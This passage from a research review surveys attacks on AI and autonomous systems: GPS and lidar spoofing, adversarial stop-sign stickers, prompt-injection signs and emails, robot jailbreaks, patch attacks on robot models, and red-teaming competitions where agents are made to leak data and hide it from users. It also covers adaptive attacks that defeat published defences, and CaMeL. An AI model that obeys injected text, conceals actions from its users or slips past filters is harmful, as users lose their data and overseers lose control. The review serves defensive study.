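### Consent, ethics rules and outdated models

Comparison groups make these trials more informative than a demonstration, but they require researchers to experiment on people, which limits what they can measure. People who expect a phishing email will look for it, so Heiding's team told recruits that they would receive targeted marketing emails and explained the deception afterwards. In the German trial, nobody gave individual consent or could opt out, because the emails were part of compulsory security training that the elected staff council had approved. But the university insisted on warning all staff beforehand, which probably reduced the number of clicks.

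Francia and colleagues decided against a field test because they would have had to send real workplaces deceptive emails about real coworkers and projects. They told participants that the messages were simulated phishing and asked what they would do. This protected everyone involved, but people who know they are judging a phishing email may respond very differently from people hurrying through their inbox.

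Recruitment, ethics review and publication also take so long that the models are often out of date when the results appear. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a journal version of Heiding's study, came out more than a year after the original and used the same 101 participants. Francia's team published a study in September 2026 that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

RAND's trial was out of date within a month. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two newer Claude models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agents solved every challenge, including those that almost all the human participants had failed, in under an hour each and for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

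They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on novices, who might give up when a process hangs or not notice that it has. They also changed the model and switched from a chatbot to an agent, so the retest can't separate the two effects. The results from participants without AI should stay useful for longer, because unaided novices are unlikely to improve as quickly as models do. Researchers can compare each new agent with those results without recruiting more people, as long as the challenges remain hard enough to tell agents apart.

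## Laboratory and road experiments: deceiving vehicles, drones and robots

An attacker can misdirect a car or drone by changing what its sensors receive, without altering its software. Researchers have tried this at every stage of operation: sensing, perceiving, planning and acting. Many early experiments tested one component on its own, so it was unclear whether the whole machine would have malfunctioned.

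### False satellite signals

A GPS receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Military signals are unpredictable by design, which makes them hard to forge. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civil signals have no encryption or authentication and follow a published format. An attacker can therefore broadcast convincing copies and slowly make them stronger than the real signals. Once the receiver follows the copies, the attacker can shift their timing so that the receiver calculates a false position.

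In June 2012, Humphreys's laboratory at the University of Texas tried this on a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The false signals indicated that the drone was rising straight up, so it descended to compensate. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, gives the transmitter's distance as half a mile (about 800 metres), while the laboratory's article for Scientific American, *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, gives about half a kilometre. The article values the drone at $80,000.

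In *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, the University of Texas at Austin called its test the first known "unequivocal demonstration" that someone could commandeer a drone with false GPS signals. The word "unequivocal" matters because Iran had already claimed, without proof, to have captured a US drone this way. The test took place in ideal conditions and the drone had no protection against false signals, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012).

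A year later the laboratory led a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with the captain's cooperation. The team operated a transmitter about the size of a briefcase from aboard the yacht, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013). The experiment therefore didn't test whether an attacker on another boat could have kept control of the signal.

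The attack imitated an ocean current. The false position first drifted sideways at 0.5 metres per second, a rate that produces an error of 200 metres in about seven minutes. The captain steered to bring the yacht back into its corridor on the chart, which moved the real yacht out of the corridor on the opposite side. The team then increased the drift to 2 metres per second until the error reached 700 metres, and kept the error at that distance. The yacht now sailed parallel to its planned route while its instruments showed it on course.

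A spare GPS receiver is no defence, because the false signals deceive both receivers. Bhatti and Humphreys designed an alarm that compares the GPS position with an estimate from the ship's compass and speed. They ran it on the recorded data with five different start times. It never detected the slow drift before the error reached 200 metres, and it detected the fast drift before 700 metres in four of the five cases. Wind and currents also push ships sideways, so an alarm sensitive enough to detect a slow attack would often give false alarms. The researchers calculated that a ship with only 200 metres to spare would get no warning in time in about 90% of the worst-case attacks, while a ship with seven kilometres to spare would almost always get one.

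They thought a receiver with two antennas was a more promising defence for ships. It can check whether the signals arrive from different directions, as they would from several satellites, or all from one transmitter. But the equipment is larger and more expensive, which is a bigger drawback on a small drone. Software can also learn to recognise false signals, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds that there are few examples to train it on, that small drones have little computing power, and that it is hard to validate in real flight.

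More recent drone experiments often leave out the radio signal. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) used a simulator to feed false positions to PX4, a widely used autopilot, and measured how far the autopilot's position estimate moved. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) used real autopilot hardware but sent the false positions as data messages, because national rules prohibit transmitting false GPS signals. These experiments can show how an autopilot reacts to a false position, but not how easily an attacker on the ground could overpower the real GPS signals.

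### False laser returns

Lidar measures distance by firing a laser pulse and timing the echo. An echo that returns after a tenth of a microsecond comes from an object 15 metres away, because light travels the 30 metres there and back in that time. An attacker can aim a laser at the sensor to add false echoes or drown out real ones. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an early experiment in which researchers sent a lidar delayed copies of the echo from a wall, and the lidar detected the wall at the wrong distance.

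To make a car detect a nonexistent vehicle, an attacker has to arrange the few false lidar points available so that the detection model mistakes them for one. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) replayed recorded false returns into Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. None of the recordings produced an obstacle, because a real vehicle about seven metres ahead covers a much wider angle and returns many more points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) considers an attacker at the roadside or in another car who does not know the details of the model and tries to create a false vehicle five to eight metres ahead. In Baidu's simulator, a false vehicle like this made a fast-moving car brake hard.

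For years, nobody had shown that these attacks worked at normal road speeds. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues at the security conference NDSS in 2025, reviewed eight earlier physical experiments, none of which had hit a target moving faster than 5 km/h or more than 15 metres away. In their own experiments, the researchers attacked a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away.

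Aiming the laser was the hardest part, because a lidar on a distant car's roof is too small for an ordinary camera to pick out. The earlier vision-based method worked only up to about five metres. Sato's team used an infrared camera, which shows the lidar's own laser light as a bright spot, and a motor that kept the attacking laser pointed at the lidar. They tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane by flooding the lidar with pulses. The table gives the results for two lidars at 60 km/h, and how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack.

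| Distance from pedestrian | Livox Horizon: attack success | Livox Horizon: detection without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success | Hesai AT128: detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |

In the Livox test, the attack hid the pedestrian for nearly all of the time in which a car at 60 km/h could still have stopped. At that speed, a car covers the distance from 70 to 20 metres in three seconds, and it needs about 20 metres to brake even if it reacts instantly. The Hesai result is weaker than it looks from the success rates, because at 20 to 30 metres the software missed the pedestrian about half of the time without any attack. If an attack counts as successful whenever the software misses the pedestrian,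 the 50% success rate at that distance may mean that the attack had no effect.

A person drove the car in these runs, so the runs tested only what the software would have missed. In a separate test, the team attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres from an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h when attacked. The team also created a ghost wall, and the vehicle, travelling at 15 km/h, stopped in front of it. The researchers claim to be the first to attack a vehicle at realistic speed and distance, and the first to attack one controlled by real driving software. They think an attack would also work under both conditions at once, but their site was not suitable for testing this.

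Some newer lidars resist these attacks because of features meant mainly to stop lidars from interfering with each other. Many randomise the timing of their pulses, which defeats ghost-object attacks that depend on predicting the scan. The ghost wall worked only because the team used an older lidar with a predictable pattern. Others, including the Hesai AT128, give their pulses a fingerprint, such as a varying gap between two pulses, and reject echoes that don't match. A simple flood of pulses removed at most about 20% of the points from two such lidars. Sato and colleagues raised this to 96% and 100% by timing the flood to the lidar's scan. More complex fingerprints would need more laser pulses, which could harm people's eyes.

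A car's software could also recognise the attack by the distinctive scatter of random points that the flood leaves, then slow the car down, as a human driver would in fog. This would prevent some collisions, but an attacker who only wanted to block traffic would still succeed.

Comparing the lidar data with a camera image also helps, but an attacker can sometimes defeat this check using only a laser. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles* reports that false points can pass the check if the attacker places them carefully within a certain part of the camera's view. This is probably because a single camera image gives an object's direction much more precisely than its distance. False points in line with a real car can match the image and still put the car at the wrong distance.

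A cross-check also helps less if the software gives the lidar more weight than the other sensors. Zhang and colleagues traced how errors spread and found that several of the lidar attacks they analysed lead to a crash or a wrong path only under this condition. Hiding an object also takes a sustained attack at close range. Sato's team argues that the most autonomous cars rely heavily on lidar. But the team describes only lidar-based obstacle detection in its Autoware test, so the collision is weak evidence of how a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor would behave. Robotaxi companies may also have undisclosed countermeasures, and the team warned several companies before publishing.

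*SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes the first practical lidar attack on the software a self-driving vehicle uses to work out its own position. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) disturbs the sensor's circuits with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser, so a defence that only checks laser pulses might not stop it.

### Altered signs and the patch formula

An attacker can also alter the scene without tampering with the sensor. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues describe the best-known example in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a model classified it as a speed limit sign. They designed the stickers to look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

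Researchers already knew how to make a model misread a digital image by changing its pixels slightly. Many of these changes don't survive printing, because the camera may not pick up such small differences, and the sign looks different from every distance and angle. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for one pattern that would work across many views. Their method finds the change δ that minimises

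λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the change in colour at each point of the image.
- M is a mask, equal to 1 where the stickers go and 0 everywhere else, so M·δ is the part of the change that the attacker will actually print.
- ‖M·δ‖ measures the size of that change, and λ sets how much a large change counts against the pattern.
- NPS, the non-printability score, is higher when the pattern uses colours that a printer can't reproduce.
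- xᵢ is one image of the sign, at a particular distance and angle and in particular light.
- Tᵢ moves, turns and resizes the pattern to fit the sign in that image.
- f is the model under attack, and y\* is the wrong answer the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45".
- J is the loss, which is small when the model's answer is close to y\*.
- E is the average over all the images xᵢ.

An attacker who would accept any wrong answer can instead maximise the model's error on the correct label.

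Averaging the loss over many views makes the pattern robust. Suppose one pattern gives the model 99% confidence in the wrong answer in one view out of ten, but only 1% in the other nine. Another gives it 60% in all ten. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that confidence, a common choice, the average is about 4.1 for the first pattern and 0.5 for the second. The search therefore selects the second pattern, which works moderately well in every view. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values does badly because those values change whenever the camera moves. The team used real photographs of signs as well as computer-altered ones because simulated changes can miss some real-world effects.

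The researchers tested the stop signs on two models they had built themselves. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of angle and distance (5 to 40 feet). In the drive-by tests, they filmed each sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

| Alteration | Model | Success in stationary tests | Success in drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
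| Printed poster covering the sign | Trained on US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers, abstract pattern | Trained on US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers, graffiti-like words | Trained on US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers, abstract pattern | Trained mainly on German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These results assume an attacker with full access to each model, including its parameters, and the team left open whether the method would work without it. The models were only classifiers, which name the object in an image that contains little else, and the researchers cropped each image by hand. With partly random cropping, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on one model and 60% on the other. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group showed that the stickers did not fool leading detectors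 of the time. Eykholt's team later reported an improved version that did.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. The paper describes this as the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial classification system. The attack was on only one car, so it gave little idea of how many others were vulnerable.

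### What happened on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, also presented at NDSS in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from them. They chose three published attacks, including Eykholt's, that had already worked on AI models they were not designed for. Because carmakers keep their AI models secret, the researchers designed each pattern on two public ones and hoped it would also work on the cars.

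Only 2 of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign succeeded (6.7%), while the average success rate in the original papers was 51.6% when attacks were moved between models. Both successes were against the stop sign function of one popular car and worked in all three runs, so the low average hides a serious weakness in that car. One of the two was Eykholt's attack, whose original success rate on unfamiliar models was only 18.9%.

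Three runs per combination can't rule out a moderately effective attack. An attack that works a third of the time has about a 30% chance of failing all three runs. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph, in bright afternoon light. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, but this assumes that one car model represents its whole brand.

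While investigating the failures, the researchers found that many of the cars stored signs they had detected. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars stored the detection until they had passed the sign's location, whereas object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, usually stores one for no more than about three seconds.

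Eykholt's team had expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, in which case fooling 84.8% of them would be enough. But if the car stores a sign after one correct reading, the remaining 15.2% could defeat the attack. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a stop sign, and the attack hides the sign 90% of the time, the chance of hiding it all ten times is only 35% (0.9¹⁰). Wang and colleagues recalculated published results on this basis and found that some success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

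The same memory makes it easier to trick a car into detecting a sign that doesn't exist, because one false detection is enough. If a fake sign has a 10% chance of fooling the car at each of ten moments, it has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once. Carmakers who rely on memory to protect against hidden signs may therefore need a separate check for fake ones.

Memory also can't fully explain why so many of the attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, while the car that two attacks fooled did store stop signs. Differences between the public models and the cars' own models probably mattered too, so a carmaker should not assume its cars are safe from an attacker who obtains or copies its model.

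### Signs that give instructions

Some newer machines use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to decide what to do. An attacker may be able to control such a machine by placing a sign written in ordinary words in view of its camera, which is a form of prompt injection.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on three simulated or recorded tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a car had to decide whether to brake for pedestrians, and another drone had to find a particular police car. The attacker could send images to the model and see its answers, but could not access its parameters. The attacker also knew the instructions that the machine's developer had given the model, which is a strong assumption, although such instructions sometimes leak.

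The team used a language model to propose short commands and learn from the target's responses, then searched for the wording and colours that worked best across a set of images. The table shows how often the target gave the answer the attacker wanted on images that the search had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
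| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The effect of the sign is the difference between the two columns for each model. For driving, InternVL2.5, a small open-weight model, gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without the sign, and the sign added only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it was better at reading text. Both models are now old. Newer ones may read signs better but also be harder to manipulate, and we can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

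The wording usually mattered more than the appearance. On the landing task, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 6% of the time when the sign had badly chosen words in optimised colours, and 26% of the time when it had better words in plain colours. Optimising both raised the figure to 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that few bystanders would understand.

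The team also tested printed signs against a small robotic car while another robot blocked its way. The researchers took photographs with the car's camera in different positions and lighting and recorded the model's decisions. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the car to go forward 4% of the time. With a sign on the other robot it did so 88% of the time, and with a sign beside the road 93%. For InternVL2.5, the rate was 17% without a sign, 54% with a sign on the robot and 42% with one beside the road. In one of its explanations, GPT-4o mentioned the risk of a collision but still concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed.

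The team used a flight simulator to test whether the drone would correct a wrong decision in later images as it approached two roofs. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the roof with debris had a sign, it landed there in 92% of the runs.

A developer could try to remove all text from the images, but self-driving cars sometimes have to follow handwritten signs from road workers. Accepting instructions only from approved people might work at home, where the robot could have a list of them, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues argue that the machine has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation, but they didn't test such a defence.

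### Talking a robot into harmful acts

An attacker who can talk to a robot directly can manipulate it without a sign. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, an early automated method for making robots controlled by language models carry out requests they should refuse. It adapts an earlier attack on chatbots. One model writes a request, the target responds, and another model rates the response from one (harmless) to ten (a successful jailbreak). The first model uses the rating to write a better request, and the process repeats.

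To jailbreak a robot, an attacker must get the model to produce commands the robot can execute, not just harmful text. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, warns that a model may refuse a command in words and still generate the code to carry it out. A safety test that checks only the robot's replies would wrongly count this as a successful defence. The survey notes RoboPAIR's high success rates but adds that such methods need a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target. A passer-by usually has neither the time nor the access to attack a delivery robot this way.

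### Models that turn images and words directly into movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and directly outputs a robot's movements. Unlike the systems that Burbano's team attacked, a model that outputs only movements produces no written decision that a filter could check before the machine acts.

Attackers can adapt the patch method to these models by aiming for a wrong movement instead of a wrong label. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) places one natural-looking patch in the robot's view and tries to steer the robot towards a movement the attacker chooses. The attacker can't change the robot's instructions or its model. The study considers both attackers with full access to the model and attackers who can only submit images and instructions and see the predicted movements. If a robot company builds on an open-weight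 model, an attacker may get close to full access by downloading it. As in Eykholt's method, the researchers optimise a single patch over many scenes.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the pattern on a ball in the robot's workspace, where several cameras can see it from different sides. The attacker sees only the model's outputs and wants the robot to fail at its task. This goal is less ambitious than making the robot perform a chosen movement, because a robot can fail in many ways. It may also be less dangerous, since a robot arm that misses a cup usually does less harm than one an attacker can direct at a person. Any unfamiliar object might confuse a robot, so a comparison with a plain ball helps show whether the pattern causes the failure.

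Robots are in one respect harder to attack than sign classifiers, because each wrong movement changes what the camera sees next and the attacker can't know all of the images in advance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, note that earlier patch attacks assumed that the attacker could observe the robot's entire run. In their attack, the attacker sees only the beginning and has to commit to one patch for the rest. The patch makes it harder for the model to identify the objects in its instructions and also bends the robot's path, so errors in perception and movement add up. It significantly reduced the robots' task completion rate in simulation and on real hardware. The attack still depends on information from inside the model, because the attacker decides where to put the patch using the model's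 attention maps, which show which parts of the image influence it most.

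## Laboratory experiments: attacks on generative models and agents

In Burbano's experiments, a printed sign could redirect cars and drones because the model treated the words on the sign as an instruction. Agents that read email, web pages and code have the same weakness, and attackers can exploit it remotely. Researchers have also tested attacks in which users write prompts that get a model to break its rules, outsiders plant documents in its training data, and customers copy the model by sending it questions.

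### Prompt injection through email

In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described an attack they called indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the model will later find it and never talks to the model directly. They demonstrated it on applications they had built and on real products such as Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot.

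Suppose Maria asks her agent to summarise her unread email. The software around the model fetches the messages and adds their text after her request in the model's input. One message contains a line asking the agent to end the summary with a fact about penguins. If the summary ends that way, the injection has worked. The sender did not break into anything. As with the doctored CV, nothing marked the line as data rather than an instruction.

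Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an attack in which a line hidden in a message tells an AI agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The attacker controls only that one message and can't see the user's request or the agent's answer. But the attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes, so an attack that works on one agent in 200 would still compromise about five.

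Stealing data this way requires an agent that can access private data, read text from strangers and send data out. The attacker reaches the agent through the text it reads. An email assistant has all three abilities by design. An agent that only summarises public web pages has no private data to steal, and one that searches a company's files without email or web access can't send them anywhere.

Companies often run agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what software can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send secrets in a plausible message. An attacker who only wants to cause damage doesn't even need a way to send data out, because an agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files is already dangerous.

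### Public competitions to break agents

Gray Swan, an AI-testing company, runs public red-teaming competitions, in which participants have permission to attack a system to find its flaws. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition in spring 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make agents with simulated tools leak private data, produce prohibited content or take forbidden actions. Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of scenario.

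Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while direct attacks, typed into the chat, succeeded in 5.7%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions (36.8% against 4.2%). Participants chose their own methods, so some of the difference may come from which scenarios they attacked with each method. But models may also be less likely to resist text that a tool returns than an insistent user.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor that allowed only indirect attacks. Success was also harder, because in most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give the user an answer that revealed nothing about it. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

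| | Spring 2025 competition | Successor, reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

The models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed, so the similar success rates don't show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. Differences between models in the same competition are more informative. Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Kimi K2 scored about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of scientific knowledge, but only 4.8% of attempts against it succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

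Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, but the successes were unevenly spread across scenarios. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attacks. In fact 24 had none, partly because people probably concentrated on the scenarios where they were making progress. An attacker may therefore find some tasks easy to hijack and others nearly impossible, even after many attempts.

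The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked unusually well on other models. The researchers tried 44 of them, which succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker who develops a method against the strongest model can thus expect to reuse it widely.

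Unlike a stranger sending an email, these attackers could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but they had only one message to do it. Gray Swan has continued to hold rounds, most recently in August 2026. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, described a new three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

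### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers have published many defences against these attacks, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for each of 12 such defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks. In most of the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

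| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark which text to trust; repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction, tuned on earlier attacks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on harmful requests | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
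| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The remaining two defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, also failed. On a selection of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke all of them.

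MetaSecAlign's original result shows why testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks is misleading. Attacks from such a set succeeded only 2% of the time, but that is the success rate of an attacker who picks from the set at random. A real attacker who finds one text that works will use it every time, and can also write new ones. Developers often make the problem worse by training the defence on attacks much like those in the test. The defence then learns to recognise those attacks, so its score is a poor measure of how well it stops new ones.

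Nasr's team gave its attackers plenty of computing power and, when they targeted screening models, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The results therefore show that these defences can fail, but not how much an attack would cost a criminal. Someone who emails a stranger's agent doesn't receive a score, but can often buy the same product and practise on his own account. The team still considers screening useful against careless attackers, though it also flags harmless text. They conclude that testing can never prove a defence secure, and that the most a developer can do is try hard to break it without succeeding.

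### One model, five very different scores

Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1 show how much a current model's score depends on the attacker. Some tests also measured the effect of probes, which inspect the text that tools return and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Success per attempt, no probes | Success per attempt, with probes |
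|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | 0.1% | – |
| Coding, automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, newer and stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% (probes plus a check on risky actions) |

On the fixed set, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, while the best result for another company's model was 9.2%. Fable 5.1 was much less resistant to the stronger coding attacker, which succeeded in more than half of its attempts and in 38 of 40 scenarios. Probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

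Anthropic traced these successes to another safeguard in Fable 5.1, a filter meant to stop people from using the model for hacking. When a request triggers the filter, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. About 64% of the requests in this test triggered it, and every successful attack was on the older model, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% against Opus 4.8. The safeguard against hacking therefore exposed users to another kind of misuse. The fixed set gave almost no sign of this, since the same fallback arrangement had failed only once in 1,653 runs.

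None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered led to a successful attack. Gray Swan trains its automated attackers on earlier Claude models, so one trained on Fable 5.1 might do better. However, Anthropic considers the test much harsher than real life because the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios.

Earlier in 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In the September test, no attack got past its browser defences in 110 scenarios. However, the new attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5 as a coding agent without probes. The model's failure rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed set also rose, from 2.0% to 4.8%. The newer version of that test had more attacks and scenarios and included the fallback to older models, and either change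 could explain the rise.

OpenAI has also moved away from fixed tests. *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models had reached the ceiling of the commonly used tests. OpenAI therefore trained a model to attack its other models and used the results to make them more robust.

### CaMeL: limiting what a deceived agent can do

Training and filters make an agent less likely to follow instructions from untrusted sources. Another approach assumes that it sometimes will, and limits the harm that can result. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper recommends agents with narrower capabilities, since general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe with current language models.

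The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it builds on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model plans and the quarantined model reads. Suppose Maria asks her agent to send a summary of today's email to her colleague Dana:

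1. The privileged model sees only Maria's request. It writes a short program that fetches today's messages, asks the quarantined model for a summary and sends the summary to Dana.
2. An interpreter, a piece of ordinary software, runs this program. It fetches the messages without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
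4. The interpreter labels the summary with its origin. Before it sends the email, it checks the label against rules such as who may receive private data.

An attacker who hides an instruction in one of the messages can still spoil the summary or mislead Dana with false information, but can no longer add a step to the program. The labels deal with attacks that leave the plan unchanged. If Maria asks the agent to send a file to the address in a client's latest message, an attacker who controls that message can supply his own address. A rule can block this by forbidding the agent to send private files to an address that came from untrusted text. But somebody has to write such rules, and a rule that is too strict will also block files meant for the real client.

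*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance and data tasks, with teams of agents running on five models. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures arose because the privileged model must commit to a plan before it sees any data. If a CaMeL agent finds an unexpected problem, it can't add a step as an ordinary agent can, because it can take only the paths in its program.

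In a separate test of prompt injection, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the set of attacks was fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. CaMeL's design is a stronger argument for it than these results, because the attacker's text never reaches the model that plans.

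That protection can fail when agents work together. The researchers built a team in which one agent searched a database and another sent messages, and CaMeL protected each agent separately. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first agents as data. The coordinating agent then included the instruction in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as its user's and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. All the attacks that got past CaMeL in the larger test worked this way.

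The team's fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. No attack in the test succeeded against it, but it lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average. It also inherits a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can fail to track that a value depended on untrusted text.

The loss of performance is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write the whole plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it predicts. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can still alter the screen so that the agent takes the wrong branch, such as one that leads to a malicious website.

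### Jailbreaks and the limits of filters

CaMeL does nothing against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user, whose request CaMeL trusts. He sees every answer and can keep trying.

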